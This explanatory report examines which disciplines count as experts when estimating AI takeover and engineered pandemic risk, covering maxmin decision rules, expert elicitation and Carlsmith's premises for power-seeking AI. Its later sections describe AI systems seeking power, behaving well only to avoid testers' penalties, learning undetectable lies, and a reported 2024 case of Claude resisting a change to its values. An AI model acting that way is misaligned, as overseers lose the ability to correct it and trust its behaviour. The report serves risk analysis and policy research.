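# Which Disciplines Count as Domain Experts on AI Takeover and Engineered Pandemic Risk

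## What is a set of priors, and why does the choice of experts shape it?

An AI takeover or an engineered pandemic might kill a large part of humanity or end its control over its own affairs. Governments and private foundations fund work to prevent both, and how much they should spend depends partly on how likely each one is. An insurer can price fire cover by counting past fires, but neither of these disasters has happened, so in practice planners who want a probability ask experts.

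The experts' probability estimates differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. A planner can accept a whole collection of probabilities as reasonable and look for a decision that works acceptably under all of them. Decision theorists call such a collection a set of priors, where a prior is the probability someone gives to an event before the evidence that would settle it arrives. The planner must still decide whose estimates to include. The people chosen form a panel, and the stated criterion for choosing them is a selection rule.

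### The two risks and their outcomes

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes, and people cannot win it back. An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that somebody has altered or built, for instance to make it spread faster or escape existing vaccines. The release may be an attack or a laboratory accident. Natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza do not count. An attack with an unaltered natural pathogen is a borderline case, so anyone writing a survey question has to state whether it counts.

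AI takeover and engineered pandemics are causes, so a probability estimate also needs a specified outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity up to 2100. The institute's account of the AI questions, written with Rose Hadshar, defines catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. A third outcome, disempowerment, is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. AI takeover is disempowerment by definition, whereas an engineered pandemic might kill billions and still leave the survivors in control of their future.

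An estimate of one outcome cannot replace an estimate of another, because the ratio between them depends on the cause. The median generalist forecaster in the tournament put the probability of catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%, a ratio of less than six. For engineered pathogens, which the institute covered in a follow-up survey, the figures were 0.8% and 0.01%, a ratio of eighty. Disempowerment can occur without catastrophe or extinction, since an AI takeover that killed no one would meet neither threshold.

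Estimates by different authors raise the same problem. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2120 at 10%, and he defines the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar and the institute note that this is strictly broader than their own definition of extinction. They also list the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% for the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. If a planner put Ord's 10% and the forecasters' 0.38% into one set, the range would be wide partly because the questions were worded differently.

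### The maxmin rule

The textbook theory of choice under uncertainty requires a person to assign one probability to each event. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case that does not fit this theory, and *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from it. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, red or black, but in an undisclosed proportion. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think black is less than 50% likely in B. By the same reasoning, they must think red is less than 50% likely in B, yet the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

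The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls urn A a case of risk, where the probabilities are known, and urn B a case of ambiguity, where they are not. It also cites experiments in which fewer people preferred urn A than is usually assumed. AI takeover and engineered pandemics are like urn B because their probabilities are unknown.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information about urn B to form one prior, considers several, and values each bet at its worst. Suppose the person thinks that the share of black balls in B could be anything from 40% to 60%. A bet on black from B is then worth $40 at worst, a bet on red from B is worth $40 at worst, and either bet on A is worth $50. The general rule, maxmin expected utility, scores each option by its expected value under the worst prior in the set and picks the option with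 the best score. In symbols, the score of an option f is

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C }

where C is the set of priors, P is any one prior in it, u gives the value of each outcome, and the integral is the expected value of f if P is correct. For a single event whose probability lies somewhere between a low and a high figure, the expected value changes in a straight line as the probability changes. The minimum therefore always falls at one end of the range, and the estimates in between have no effect on the score.

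The paper's main theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, shows that a person chooses as if by the maxmin rule for some set C if and only if their preferences satisfy five conditions. Three of these are standard. The fourth, certainty-independence, weakens a familiar axiom. If a person prefers f to g, the preference must hold when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an option that gives the same result whatever happens. The usual axiom requires this for a mixture with any option, which rules out a preference for hedging. The fifth condition, uncertainty aversion, requires a person who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. With urn B, a person can hedge by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour, which gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

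The theorem derives the set of priors from a person's own choices. It doesn't cover how to build a set from other people's opinions, so a planner who fills C with experts' estimates adds the assumption that these experts, and no others, determine what is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a set of priors as a "credal committee" in which each probability function is one member's opinion. When a planner uses an expert panel, the committee members are real people whom someone has to choose.

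*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the maxmin rule with a stricter standard, under which one option beats another only if its expected value is at least as high under every prior in the set. This standard is hard to dispute, but it gives the planner no answer whenever the panel disagrees about which option is better.

Sets of priors can also lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. Someone who applies the maxmin rule to each bet alone, with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability of heads, refuses both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Looking ahead to the second offer solves the problem in this case, but a planner who settles one budget line at a time may not look ahead. Another problem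 is that a range from 0 to 1 will stay that wide after any ordinary amount of evidence. If a panel member answers exactly zero, the bottom of the range stays at zero, because Bayesian updating never changes a probability of zero.

### Averaging the estimates instead

The older approach is to merge the experts' estimates into one. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* describes a decision maker who knows little about a subject, consults several experts, and must combine what they report. The simplest method is a weighted average of their probabilities, p* = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, with weights that add to one. The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest expected value under p*.

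Once the planner has done this, the disagreement no longer affects the decision. The planner acts as if they had believed p* all along, so they have no reason to prefer urn A to urn B. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has questioned panels of experts about climate change and the cost of nuclear reactors, argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* for showing the range of experts' answers instead. He objects that when experts work from very different models of the science, the combined figure may not represent anyone's judgment.

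Averaging lets every estimate count and keeps any single extreme one from controlling the decision, but the weights are hard to set. A weather service can weight its forecasters by their past errors, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The maxmin rule needs no weights within the set, though the planner still has to either include or exclude each expert entirely.

### Whom a planner might ask

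Most candidate experts come from six disciplines. Machine learning researchers build or study AI systems and publish in the field's main venues. Alignment researchers work on making advanced AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Economists study how firms, states and workers respond to incentives, which affects how quickly AI spreads and how much authority people hand over to it. Virologists study viruses and how they infect cells, so they can help predict what a given alteration to a virus would do. Epidemiologists study how disease moves through populations and how isolation or vaccination slows it. Biosecurity specialists study how to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous pathogens, which involves attackers and laboratory rules as well as biology.

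A planner admits people from these fields as domain experts for their specialist knowledge. Superforecasters are generalists who qualify through their accurate record on short-run forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the two groups in its tournament as having distinct claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Hadshar and the institute found limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI or to forecasts many years ahead, so it is uncertain how far their claim reaches.

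### What happens when a group joins or leaves

Four imaginary groups, A, B, C and D, put the probability of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%. The catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, and a safeguard that costs 5 units would certainly prevent it. The expected loss from doing nothing is 100 times the probability, so for a planner who uses a single probability, the safeguard is worth buying when that probability is above 5%.

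| Panel | Range | Worst expected loss from doing nothing | Maxmin rule | Average | Choice by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1% to 10% | 10 | buy | 4.25% | do not buy |
| without D | 1% to 4% | 4 | do not buy | 2.33% | do not buy |
| without C | 1% to 10% | 10 | buy | 4.33% | do not buy |
| without A | 2% to 10% | 10 | buy | 5.33% | buy |

Under the maxmin rule, the decision depends only on group D's estimate. Adding or removing group C doesn't affect it, because group C's estimate lies within the range of the others. Every change of membership changes the average, but only removing group A, the most optimistic group, raises it above the 5% line.

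Group A makes no difference to the maxmin choice because a catastrophe never leaves this planner better off, so the worst prior is always the one with the highest probability of catastrophe. Group A would matter if the planner instead scored the safeguard by its gain over doing nothing, which is 100 times the probability minus 5. The worst prior would then be group A's 1%, the score would be minus 4, and the planner would refuse the safeguard. The theorem supports only the first method, because certainty-independence lets the planner shift every outcome by the same amount, and the loss from doing nothing varies between outcomes. A planner can still use the second method without noticing, since budget papers usually describe a project by what it adds. Working out the decisions that follow from the groups' real estimates is more complicated than this.

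### How experts' judgments become numbers

Expert elicitation means asking experts for carefully reasoned judgments, often as probabilities, about uncertain quantities in their own field. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends it as one of the few ways to synthesize scientific knowledge when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Morgan accepts it on similar terms but warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for research. He also doubts that every subject has experts who can make useful predictions. His doubts grow the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, and both AI takeover and engineered pandemics depend heavily on that behavior.

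Much of the interviewer's craft is guarding against known errors. People who start from a first guess tend to adjust too little from it, so the interviewer asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. Morgan gives the example of a colleague estimating how long the drive to the airport will take. The colleague first gives a maximum of 45 minutes, then remembers a trip that took an hour, and raises the maximum to 65. Interviewers also ask for numbers because words are too vague. When members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency attached probabilities to the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could mean differed between members by four orders of magnitude.

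Morgan chooses experts to capture the range of responsible judgment in a field. Unlike an opinion pollster, he looks for people who represent every major school of thought, whether or not their numbers match each school's share of the profession. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists the choice of experts among the key issues.

Surveys and tournaments on AI and pandemics usually question more people, more briefly, and report each group's median, the estimate with half of the group above it and half below. If five people answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median would be 1% and the mean 9.3%. If the last person changed 40% to 90%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay at 1%. Estimates of rare disasters often spread out like this, so a mean would mostly reflect the one or two highest answers.

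The median's stability means it can hide a long upper tail. *metaculus and medians*, a post about the forecasting site Metaculus, criticizes this using a forecast of monkeypox infections. The site displayed a median of about 250,000 cases, but the mean of the same forecast was about 1.7 million because the forecast included a small chance of a very large outbreak. That median summarizes one pooled forecast of a case count, whereas a survey median summarizes the answers of a group of people, but the problem is the same. A planner who gave the five invented respondents equal weight would have to act on their mean, 9.3%.

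The range of a set of priors depends on whether the planner enters individual answers or group medians. If the planner enters all five answers, the range runs from 0.1% to 40%, and a single respondent sets the worst case. If the planner enters only the median, the group contributes 1%, and the two higher answers are left out of the set. That is tolerable when the high answers are careless, but it conflicts with Morgan's aim when a discipline has two settled schools, because the median then falls in the larger school or between the two, where few people's views lie. The planner can enter each school as a separate group, but has to decide where one ends and the next begins, and that boundary becomes part of the selection rule.

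## What makes someone an expert on a catastrophe that has never happened?

People usually recognize experts by their results. A good mechanic repairs the car, and a good weather forecaster predicts tomorrow's rain correctly more often than a layperson. Nobody has results like these for AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, so a planner who wants domain experts on a panel needs another test. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several, and a person who qualifies as an expert under one may not qualify under another.

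### What an expert has to know

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skills to answer new questions in it. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) distinguishes the questions a field exists to answer from questions about the existing evidence and prominent researchers' views on it. Goldman concedes that someone who has mastered only the evidence and the debate is an expert in a weak sense. If two scholars know the same literature but reach opposite conclusions, at most one of them is an expert in the strong sense.

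Some people may have strong expertise on whether AI systems will take control from humanity, but nobody can show it because nobody knows the answer. A planner can test for weak expertise today by asking candidates to explain the main arguments on each side and say who holds them. Well-informed people on either side would pass, but a diligent journalist might too.

Another definition doesn't require an expert's conclusions to be true. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) requires enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day under this definition, although many of his views were mistaken. The definition suits a planner better because people can inspect a candidate's evidence and skills before the outcome is known. It also allows for expertise on open questions, where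 experts contribute mainly by recognizing how much is unknown. An expert on AI takeover might properly answer with a range from 0.1% to 20%, and the planner could include both ends in the set of priors.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory experts, who can do a field's work and add to it, from interactional experts, who have spent long enough among practitioners to discuss the work fluently but could not do it themselves. A biosecurity specialist who has never handled a virus may have enough interactional expertise in virology to understand a virologist's estimate and notice when it rests on a weak assumption. But some of what a virologist knows comes only from practice, such as how often a promising alteration fails in the laboratory, and a planner needs that knowledge to judge how hard an attacker's task would be. No one has contributory expertise in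 the whole path to an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

Planners often have to choose between specialists who disagree, without being experts themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, third parties' assessments of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

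Arguments are of limited help to a novice choosing between two experts, because the novice cannot check most of the premises. The novice can notice, though, when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that practiced debaters can look better informed than they are.

Counting heads works only when the experts are partly independent, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Let H be the claim that a highly capable AI system would resist being switched off, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. On learning what X believes, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

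P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

On learning that Y agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

If Y copies whatever X thinks, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that following the majority is often a bad idea.

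In a young field such as alignment research, many people may have formed their views from the same few writers, so their estimates may not be independent. How much harm this does depends on how the planner uses the estimates. If ten followers repeat a leader's estimate of 20%, an equally weighted average counts it ten more times. The followers make no difference under the maxmin rule, because the leader's 20% is already in the set.

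Degrees and professional licenses are third-party assessments, and they too rest on agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone can judge laboratory work, but weak evidence that they understand terrorism, which the examiners didn't test.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases shared by a whole discipline, for instance when researchers overstate their findings to attract funds. Few candidates for either panel have no stake in the conclusions. Employees of AI companies gain if the public thinks the technology is safe, while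 organizations that work on AI safety raise money more easily if it seems dangerous. Virologists who want permission for risky experiments have a reason to play down laboratory accidents, and biosecurity specialists have a reason to stress them. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave hardly anyone, so it makes more sense to choose people with opposing interests.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person in 2000 could not have known whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone whose claims repeatedly turn out true when they can be checked must know something that others don't. A prediction about AI takeover can be fully checked only when it is too late to use the answer. Intermediate claims can be checked sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do in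 two years or how fast a new virus strain will spread.

### Practice and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions served them well. In a 2009 paper, they agreed that experience makes judgment reliable only when the environment contains regularities a person can learn and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals may be skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others without knowing which are which.

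James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to do well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to do badly. The successful groups mostly did repeated tasks involving physical things or stable rules. The others had to predict human behavior and seldom learned whether they had been right.

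Both catastrophes require a sequence of steps, and the steps differ widely on these two conditions. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Risk | Step | Regularities to learn | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Building a more capable model | Fairly strong | Weeks to months |
| AI takeover | Controlling present-day models | Moderate | Days to months |
| AI takeover | Firms and governments handing authority to AI | Weak | Years |
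| AI takeover | Controlling models that could overpower people | Unknown | None until such models exist |
| Engineered pandemic | Altering a virus in the laboratory | Strong | Days to weeks |
| Engineered pandemic | Spread through a population | Fairly strong for natural outbreaks | Weeks to months |
| Engineered pandemic | Somebody attempting a release | Weak, with few known cases | Rare, and often secret |
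| Engineered pandemic | More than 10% of humanity dying | No modern case | None |

The conditions are best met in specialists' daily work and least met at the point where a setback becomes a catastrophe. A virologist's experience therefore helps in estimating whether an alteration to a virus will work, but helps little in estimating how many people would die. Similarly, machine learning researchers' experience helps them less in predicting a loss of control than in predicting a model's abilities.

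Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which requires practice, but people can also reach reliable estimates by calculation. Nobody has practiced predicting an asteroid strike that ends civilization, yet scientists can estimate its probability. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Epidemiologists' equations for the spread of disease also apply to an engineered virus if its properties are known. No comparable theory covers an attacker's intentions or the behavior of AI systems far more advanced than today's.

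### Does every discipline trespass?

Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people pass judgment in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Pauling's mistake is easy to spot, but trespassing is harder to notice on hybrid questions, which need the evidence or skills of two or more fields. His example of a hybrid question is what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

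How likely an AI takeover is by 2100 is a hybrid question, because the answer depends on what engineers can build, how the resulting systems behave, what companies and states do with them, and whether people could regain control. Estimating the probability of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity requires virology, epidemiology, and the study of terrorism. Anyone who estimates either probability using only one field is trespassing by Ballantyne's definition. He holds that people who recognize they are trespassing have reason to be less confident unless they have a good defense, and he thinks each of the three defenses he considers is rarely available.

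One defense of ignoring another field is that it has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne thinks this justifies ignoring astrologers, and some machine learning researchers take a similar view of alignment research. He warns that it is easy to believe a field is worthless and much harder to recognize this reliably from outside. A special case of the defense works for both catastrophes. If a disaster requires several steps, it cannot be more probable than any one of them. A virologist with good grounds for thinking there is at most a 1% chance that anyone will make a particular alteration work by 2050 can infer that the risk from that alteration by then is at most 1%. What epidemiologists or terrorism researchers know about the other steps could only lower that figure.

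One discipline can justify a low estimate of the risk from a particular route to catastrophe, but a high estimate needs support from every discipline involved. A virologist who thinks altering the virus would be easy can't conclude that a catastrophe is likely, since the remaining steps might be improbable. A low estimate also covers only the route that the expert considered, and attackers or AI systems may find others.

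Another defense is that one's own field has conclusive evidence. Ballantyne replies that such evidence would probably have ended the debate. It would certainly have ended the debates over AI takeover and engineered pandemics.

The last defense is that skills transfer between fields, which Ballantyne examines using psychology experiments. In one, boys fired air guns at an underwater target, and those who had heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. In another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. Skills generally transfer best when the new task closely resembles the old one, so an epidemiologist's skills should transfer better from natural influenza to an altered strain than a machine learning researcher's would from training models to predicting how governments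 will respond to a crisis. Superforecasters depend entirely on this defense, since they apply a general skill to subjects they may not have studied. Even people whose skills transfer still need to learn the other field's evidence.

Ballantyne's critics think he is too strict. Levy and Varley's *Mind the guardrails* argues that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but adds that a justified trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing is bad for society on balance. That objection has some force here, because planners need an estimate of the whole risk and no discipline could provide one without trespassing.

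Someone who estimates the risk at 3% already doubts that the catastrophe will happen, so there is no obvious reason why modesty should lower the estimate to 1%. It would be more natural to widen it to a range, such as 0.3% to 15%. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions in other people's fields but accepts that people may investigate questions there. If modesty means giving a wider range, a single-field expert does nothing wrong by reporting such a range and explaining it, but is probably wrong to report 3% and defend it against every objection.

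Experts can also avoid trespassing. Some learn the other field properly, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. Others confine themselves to narrower questions, although these may be hybrid too. For example, how capable AI systems will be in ten years depends on investment as well as engineering. Ballantyne also counts conditional claims as part of an expert's own field. An epidemiologist who says how many people would die if a virus with stated properties escaped in a large city isn't claiming that anyone could make the virus. Experts can also work with colleagues from other fields who check their answers. Ballantyne compares this to a right of way across someone else's land, but admits that the expert may be unable to tell whether a colleague represents the other field well.

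### When only insiders can recognize an expert

Checking with a colleague from another field assumes that you can find a good one. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes fields where an outsider can't. He calls a field subtle if outsiders can't test whether its practitioners succeed. Particle physics may be subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see whether reactors work. A subtle field with no such link to a testable one is a cognitive island. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. He also allows for cognitive swamps, where tests and links exist but are so obscure that the field behaves like an island for a time.

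Nguyen does not discuss alignment research, but his terms fit it quite well. Alignment researchers develop methods for making chatbots follow instructions. Anybody can see whether a chatbot does, and machine learning researchers can repeat the experiments. But the part of the field that matters most for takeover concerns systems that could defeat human attempts to correct them, and success with today's chatbots may not carry over to those systems. Machine learning researchers can also adopt the field's training methods without endorsing its predictions, whereas nuclear engineers endorse the physics they build on. In his terms, the experimental work is connected to the mainland, while the forecasts lie somewhere in the swamp.

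A planner choosing experts on an unprecedented catastrophe faces two difficulties. First, Nguyen argues that people with different convictions will choose different experts, so a public license can't settle their dispute. For example, a planner who already fears AI will find alignment researchers perceptive, while one who doesn't will prefer their critics. Second, the chosen experts reinforce any mistake the planner began with, which creates a runaway echo chamber even when the planner is diligent and acts in good faith.

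Nguyen argues that advice can still be useful on an island, because people with partial expertise can recognize someone better than themselves. In one of his cases, an academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the narrator had missed and, after reflection, finds better than his own. Machine learning researchers are partial experts on alignment. If a planner asks those with differing views of the risk, they could identify which alignment researchers make careful arguments and which merely sound confident. Biosecurity needs this help less because virologists and epidemiologists can check much of it, but classified intelligence about attackers is a separate island.

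### The claim that nobody's probabilities deserve weight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could justify a probability in only three ways. The first is the frequency of similar past events, but no past event is similar to extinction by AI. The second is a reliable theory, as with asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is a personal judgment that people trust because the forecaster has been accurate before.

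They think accuracy on other questions proves little, and support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, so G overstates every smaller risk. A scorer grades each on a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, F's average advantage is about 0.0001, far smaller than the random variation in the scores. The scorer would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. On the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the scorer would need around a trillion.

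These totals depend on how the scorer runs the comparison. If F and G answered the same questions, the scorer could compare them question by question. This would remove most of the random variation, so roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough on the logarithmic score. Most of those questions would be about events that aren't rare and wouldn't help, so about a thousand would be enough if the scorer kept only the ones to which G answered 1%. A scorer could collect that many questions about ordinary rare events, so a habit of exaggerating small risks is detectable in principle. Concluding that someone accurate about rare events in general is also accurate about extinction would still require a further assumption.

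Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community, which they consider insular, a high estimate can signal commitment. Selection may also work the other way, since people who think a technology will probably kill everyone have a reason not to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because a democratic government should be able to justify limits on freedom to people who reasonably disagree. They do not object to forecasting as research or as a guide for private decisions.

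This argument applies less strongly to engineered pandemics, because natural pandemics and laboratory accidents provide partial precedents and epidemiology provides some theory. But an estimate of the probability that someone will try to cause a pandemic is as hard to justify as any estimate for AI takeover.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for unique and rare events are useful and can inform policy. She discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. The usual argument for this position is that governments can't avoid judging how likely a loss is. A government that declines a safeguard acts as if the probability of the loss were too low to justify the cost, even if it says nobody knows the probability. But Ellsberg's urns show that a person's choices need not match any single probability. The government may instead have a range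 in mind, though it still has to decide which probabilities are reasonable.

If a planner gives no weight to any estimate and no other evidence narrows the range, the set of priors runs from 0 to 1. Oddly, the maxmin rule then requires the planner to treat the catastrophe as certain and buy any fully effective safeguard that costs less than the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that result, as they oppose restricting AI development. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which is closer to the stricter standard of comparing options under every prior. A reader pointed out beneath their essay that such policies should also help if the risk is high, and that people who distrust all the estimates cannot be sure that restrictions would do harm.

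## Which disciplines can judge each step towards AI takeover?

No discipline covers every step towards an AI takeover, so a planner can write the steps as a causal chain and ask each discipline how likely its step is if the earlier steps have occurred. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) works through a chain of this kind in detail. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and the foundation asked reviewers from several fields to estimate each step themselves.

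### Carlsmith's six premises

The chain concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all cover the period up to 2070. He did not assign disciplines to the premises, so the last column is this report's judgment about who holds the most relevant evidence.

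| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Discipline with the best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Machine learning |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Economics |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Alignment research |
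| Serious damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Alignment research and computer security |
| Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | None, though security and international relations cover parts of it |
| Existential catastrophe: the disempowerment destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% | Philosophy |

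Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he reported only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about. He also calls the figures unstable. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

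### Whether people can and will build such systems

Machine learning researchers are best placed to judge feasibility. They can test what present systems do, and they know how performance has changed as developers spent more on computing power and data. They know less about how long investors will keep paying, which matters because the premise requires the systems to be affordable as well as feasible. They also cannot easily judge whether a system outperforms the best military strategists, which is a question for people who study strategy.

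Estimates of feasibility also go out of date quickly. Carlsmith based his 65% estimate of feasibility by 2070 on Open Philanthropy's research, expert opinion and his own view of AI progress, and he encouraged readers to substitute their own figures. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave 25%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) list published forecasts of when "transformative AI", which would do every economically valuable task better than people, will arrive. The forecasts range from 2027 to 2047, and one of the sources for 2027 is a 2024 work by Aschenbrenner. Transformative AI would have to be more capable than the systems Carlsmith considered, yet every forecast falls well before 2070. A planner should ask machine learning researchers for new estimates instead of reusing one from 2021.

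Economists know most about incentives. The economists Growiec and Prettner argue that firms will hand decisions to AI to cut costs and gain market share, and that a firm that insists on human judgment may lose out to competitors that don't. Slow human decisions would also hold back economic growth, so somebody would always have a reason to remove them. Carlsmith makes a similar point by imagining chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections for whoever employed them. During a pandemic, some people would use the chimpanzees despite the danger, and those who refused would fall behind.

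Economists lack evidence about the kind of AI that firms will want. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that most tasks don't need planning and strategic awareness, because collections of specialized systems could do the work. Whether they could is an engineering question. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, notes in his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that thousands of people and many pieces of software contribute to building something like the International Space Station, and he expects AI systems to divide up large tasks in much the same way. If he is right, comparisons with institutions would be more useful than comparisons with a single mind, and people who study organizations would have a stronger case for being on the panel. Carlsmith accepts that the distinction might matter, but is unsure how much.

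### Whether the systems pursue unintended aims

Alignment difficulty involves comparing two engineering problems. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways in any situation. He is much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, since its operators could limit its abilities, monitor it and control where it works. His 40% estimate mostly reflects this uncertainty.

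Alignment researchers have the most direct evidence, because they train models, look for unintended behavior and test ways of removing it. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's language model Claude resisted a change to its values. Good behavior in tests is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well because its aims are sound or because it can predict what its testers will penalize. Carlsmith notes that punishing a model for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. He expects visible failures, which he calls warning shots, to become rarer as systems grow more capable, whether or not alignment has improved. Alignment researchers therefore can't determine whether a model's aims are sound by counting its failures.

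*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides this part of the chain more finely, separating the claim that some capable systems will have misaligned goals from the claim that such systems will seek power. This helps when choosing experts, since a researcher might find many misaligned goals in experiments without learning whether they lead to power-seeking. The review also includes a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

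Lawyers and economists can help judge whether companies would still want to deploy a faulty system, because they know how liability, regulation and competition affect companies. Even on the technical question, alignment researchers may overestimate the risk, because people who are already worried about it are more likely to enter the field. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them".

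### Whether people could stop them

Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $770 billion, and Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He has 35% doubt about serious damage because people may respond to earlier warning shots, the systems may be too limited to do so much harm, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent mistakes on this scale.

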